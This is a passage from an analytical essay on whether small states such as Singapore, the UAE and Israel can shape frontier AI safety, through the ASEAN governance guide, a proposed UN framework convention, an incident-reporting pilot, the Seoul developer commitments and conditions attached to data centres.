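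The country has little power as a customer either. Koh reports that Singapore's use of Claude is nearly six times what its size would predict, the second-highest rate among 121 countries. But Singapore has less than 0.1% of the world's people, so even at that rate it would account for only around half a percent of worldwide use, and losing the whole market would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

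The United Kingdom shows that a country can have more influence without being home to a leading American or Chinese developer. Its AI safety institute has tested some Anthropic and OpenAI models before release since 2024. Britain started with £100 million, several times the Digital Trust Centre's budget, and hired specialists from the AI companies, so its testers could give developers information they wanted. Singapore could try to do the same in a narrower field, such as testing agents in Asian languages.

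### Diplomacy: from the ASEAN guide to a UN convention

Singapore's influence is clearest among its neighbours. In February 2024, ASEAN ministers meeting in Singapore endorsed a guide to AI governance and ethics. It has the same four main parts as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement, the management of operations and communication with those affected. An expanded guide in 2025 added generative AI.

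The ASEAN guide contains little about when a developer should stop training a dangerous model, since it is mainly for ordinary companies that build or use AI. It is also voluntary, so members can regulate differently, as Vietnam did when it passed a binding AI law in December 2025. Singapore will have another chance to set the region's agenda when it chairs ASEAN in 2027 (The Online Citizen, *Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2026). But ASEAN acts by consensus, and none of its members builds leading frontier models.

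Singapore has been more ambitious at the United Nations. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should consider every possibility, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) and *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (IANS, 2026) present this as a proposal or a call for talks, but his wording was more tentative, and he did not offer a draft.

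A framework convention is a treaty that starts with general principles and permanent institutions and leaves the harder duties for later. The UN's 1992 climate convention set a common aim and regular meetings, and the Kyoto Protocol added binding targets for rich countries five years later. This approach is useful when governments agree that there is a problem but not on what to do about it. However, the later duties may come slowly, or may never bind the countries that matter most. The United States, for example, joined the climate convention but never ratified Kyoto.

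Balakrishnan wanted safeguards that would ensure rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an international institution for technical standards, which he compared with the UN bodies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He rejected a pause, arguing that it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

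Researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI in 2024, before Singapore took up the idea. One of them, Duncan Cass-Beggs, attended the 2025 meeting in Singapore. A government can still influence a norm by adopting a think tank's idea, because the think tank cannot negotiate a convention itself.

Reactions have been supportive but limited. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common legal framework in his UN address. The same week, Singapore joined more than 20 other countries and the EU in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. Garekar describes it as a call for binding international oversight of frontier models instead of self-regulation by companies. Meanwhile, the United States and China were starting to arrange their own dialogue.

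The declaration has at least led to further work. On 28 October, leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission met online, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed the incident-reporting pilot. Interested countries would agree on categories of incidents and what information to share, then exchange it securely to learn what went wrong. The pilot would include near misses, which may fall outside existing reporting duties. Wong said that most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. AsiaOne does not report that the other leaders agreed to take part.

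Singapore chaired a UN working group on the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025, and Chee reports that Balakrishnan cites this as proof that a divided world can still agree on norms. The group reached consensus on its final report even though Russia, the United States and China were all members. But the norms it supported are voluntary, and governments have continued to hack one another.

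### What the Emirati developers promised

The UAE has a different kind of influence because the state owns or funds companies that build models. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two Emirati companies, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), were among the 16 that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

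G42 published its framework that month. It focuses on biological threats and cyberattacks, and requires stronger safeguards and security as a model becomes more capable in either area. It ranked third in the comparison of 12 developers' policies discussed earlier, though with a low score.

TII was not among those 12, which suggests that it had not published a comparable framework by then. Its promise to stop matters most before release, because TII publishes the weights of its Falcon models and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

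These commitments have probably had little practical effect so far because the Emirati models are not at the frontier. TII trained Falcon 180B, its largest model, on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023:

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than 40% of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability doesn't constrain a developer until its models get close to that level. The promise could start to constrain Emirati developers if the new data centres in Abu Dhabi allow them to train much larger models.

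The UAE was following a norm more than shaping one. South Korea and the United Kingdom, which hosted the Seoul summit, had more influence. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also published their first frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, just before or at the Paris summit. They may have planned to do so anyway, but the timing suggests a public promise with a deadline made a difference. The Singapore Consensus does not call for companies to make such a promise.

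### Can a host of data centres set safety conditions?

The UAE's data centres could give it more leverage than its models do. Take the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the data centre project in Abu Dhabi, which could power roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that in training:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10²⁰ operations per second

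At that rate, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which South Korea's safety duties apply, in about 12 days. A rule that applied only inside the UAE could therefore cover the training of a very advanced model.

In principle, a host government could require any developer that trains a model above a certain size there to share its test results first. Governments already attach conditions to data centres. When Singapore resumed approving new ones in 2022 after a pause, it chose operators partly for their energy efficiency. Model safety conditions would be harder to check, but the government could start with simple ones, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

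A host country's bargaining power grows once the developer has built there. Before construction, the developer can choose another country, so the host has reason to offer easy terms. Once the buildings and chips are in place, the developer cannot move them quickly, so the host can ask for more. Economists have seen this pattern in mining and oil, where governments often demanded better terms after foreign companies had paid for the mines and wells.

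The comparison is weaker for the UAE for three reasons. The campus needs American permission for each further chip delivery. The American cloud companies that will use it could train their most sensitive models in the United States and use Abu Dhabi only to serve customers. And a reputation for changing the terms would hurt the UAE, which presents itself as a reliable hub.

None of the publicly known terms of the UAE's agreement with the United States requires anyone to test a model before training or release. The UAE could probably add modest safety conditions that Washington also wanted, but it would have much more trouble imposing ones that Washington opposed.

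### Israel's absence

Israel has the weakest presence of the three in these channels, despite its technical strength. Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus lists a participant from an Israeli institution, and no Israeli developer made the Seoul commitments. Israel signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and later the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it has not led a frontier safety initiative comparable to Singapore's.

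Its industrial policy may explain part of this, since the 2026 draft strategy does not aim to train the largest models. The draft also seeks a role in writing international standards, which could eventually include standards for testing frontier models.

Israeli companies are more visible in frontier AI safety than their government. Irregular, a security company with Israeli founders, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A tester can influence a developer directly by finding a flaw that the developer fixes before release. But Irregular works for its customers, so the Israeli government does not decide what it tests and is not necessarily told the results.

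### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue from three premises that small states have almost no influence on frontier safety:

1. The leading developers answer to Washington or Beijing, which can regulate them, buy from them or cut off their chips.
2. Small states depend on those developers for access to models, and so avoid pressing them hard.
3. States that rely on voluntary rules at home set a weak example when they ask for binding rules abroad.

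If all three are true, a developer loses little by ignoring a small state, and a large state has no reason to copy it.

The first premise is largely right about power, though the EU has shown that a foreign government can bind American developers if its market is big enough. Singapore, Israel and the UAE lack such a market, so they can only persuade or join others.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Singapore lacked access to Mythos and still has no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models. But dependence has not stopped it from criticizing the companies. On 2 October 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, called their safeguards insufficient, and 12 days later Anthropic signed its agreement with her ministry. Mild public criticism evidently did not end the relationship, though a fine or a ban might have.

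Singapore's positions are inconsistent, as the third premise states. It signed a declaration in favour of binding oversight of frontier models, while its own guidelines on chatbots and agents remain voluntary. Its defenders can reply that a domestic law on frontier training would cover almost nobody, since no leading developer trains its models in Singapore, whereas a treaty could reach the countries where they do. That is a good reason not to pass a Singapore law on training, but it does not explain why Singapore could not require companies that sell frontier models there to report serious incidents, as it now wants governments to do together.

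### Neutral ground, skill and coalitions

A small state can still offer neutral ground. Researchers from American and Chinese companies attended the same meeting in Singapore, and each side may find it easier to travel there than to its rival's capital. This helps more with technical questions, such as how to test whether a model can build a weapon, than with a decision to limit training, which the participants have no authority to make. Neutrality also does not protect the host from the rivalry, as the United States placed Singapore under new chip licence requirements in November 2026.

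Technical skill may be a better source of influence. A developer can use a country's test even if it doesn't respect that country's power, and the British institute gained access to models partly because its work was useful. Singapore's 12-task exercise is small compared with that work. If Singapore's institute regularly found failures that companies had missed, developers would have more reason to bring it models early.

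The third reply relies on coalitions of middle powers, countries that are neither superpowers nor powerless. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries to act together instead of bargaining with the great powers one by one. Balakrishnan made a similar argument about technology in October, saying that even the superpowers do not control every part of it, so all countries will remain somewhat dependent on one another.

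Some middle powers control supplies that frontier developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. The three small states have less to withhold. The UAE has capital, land and electricity, Israel has chip designers and security experts, and Singapore is a busy hub with diplomatic experience. Each state is useful to a coalition, but developers could probably find a substitute for what any one of them offers.

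A coalition also has to keep its members from undercutting each other, since each would gain by attracting investment with lenient conditions while the others imposed strict ones. This temptation would be strong for Singapore and the UAE, which both compete to host AI companies. A common duty to report incidents is easier to sustain than a limit on training because it puts little burden on companies and gives every member useful information.

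Wong's pilot would therefore be a sensible first project for the countries behind the September declaration. It would also be a fairly clear test of their influence. If developers began to report near misses they would previously have kept to themselves, and used the coalition's agreed categories, small states would have changed how frontier companies behave.
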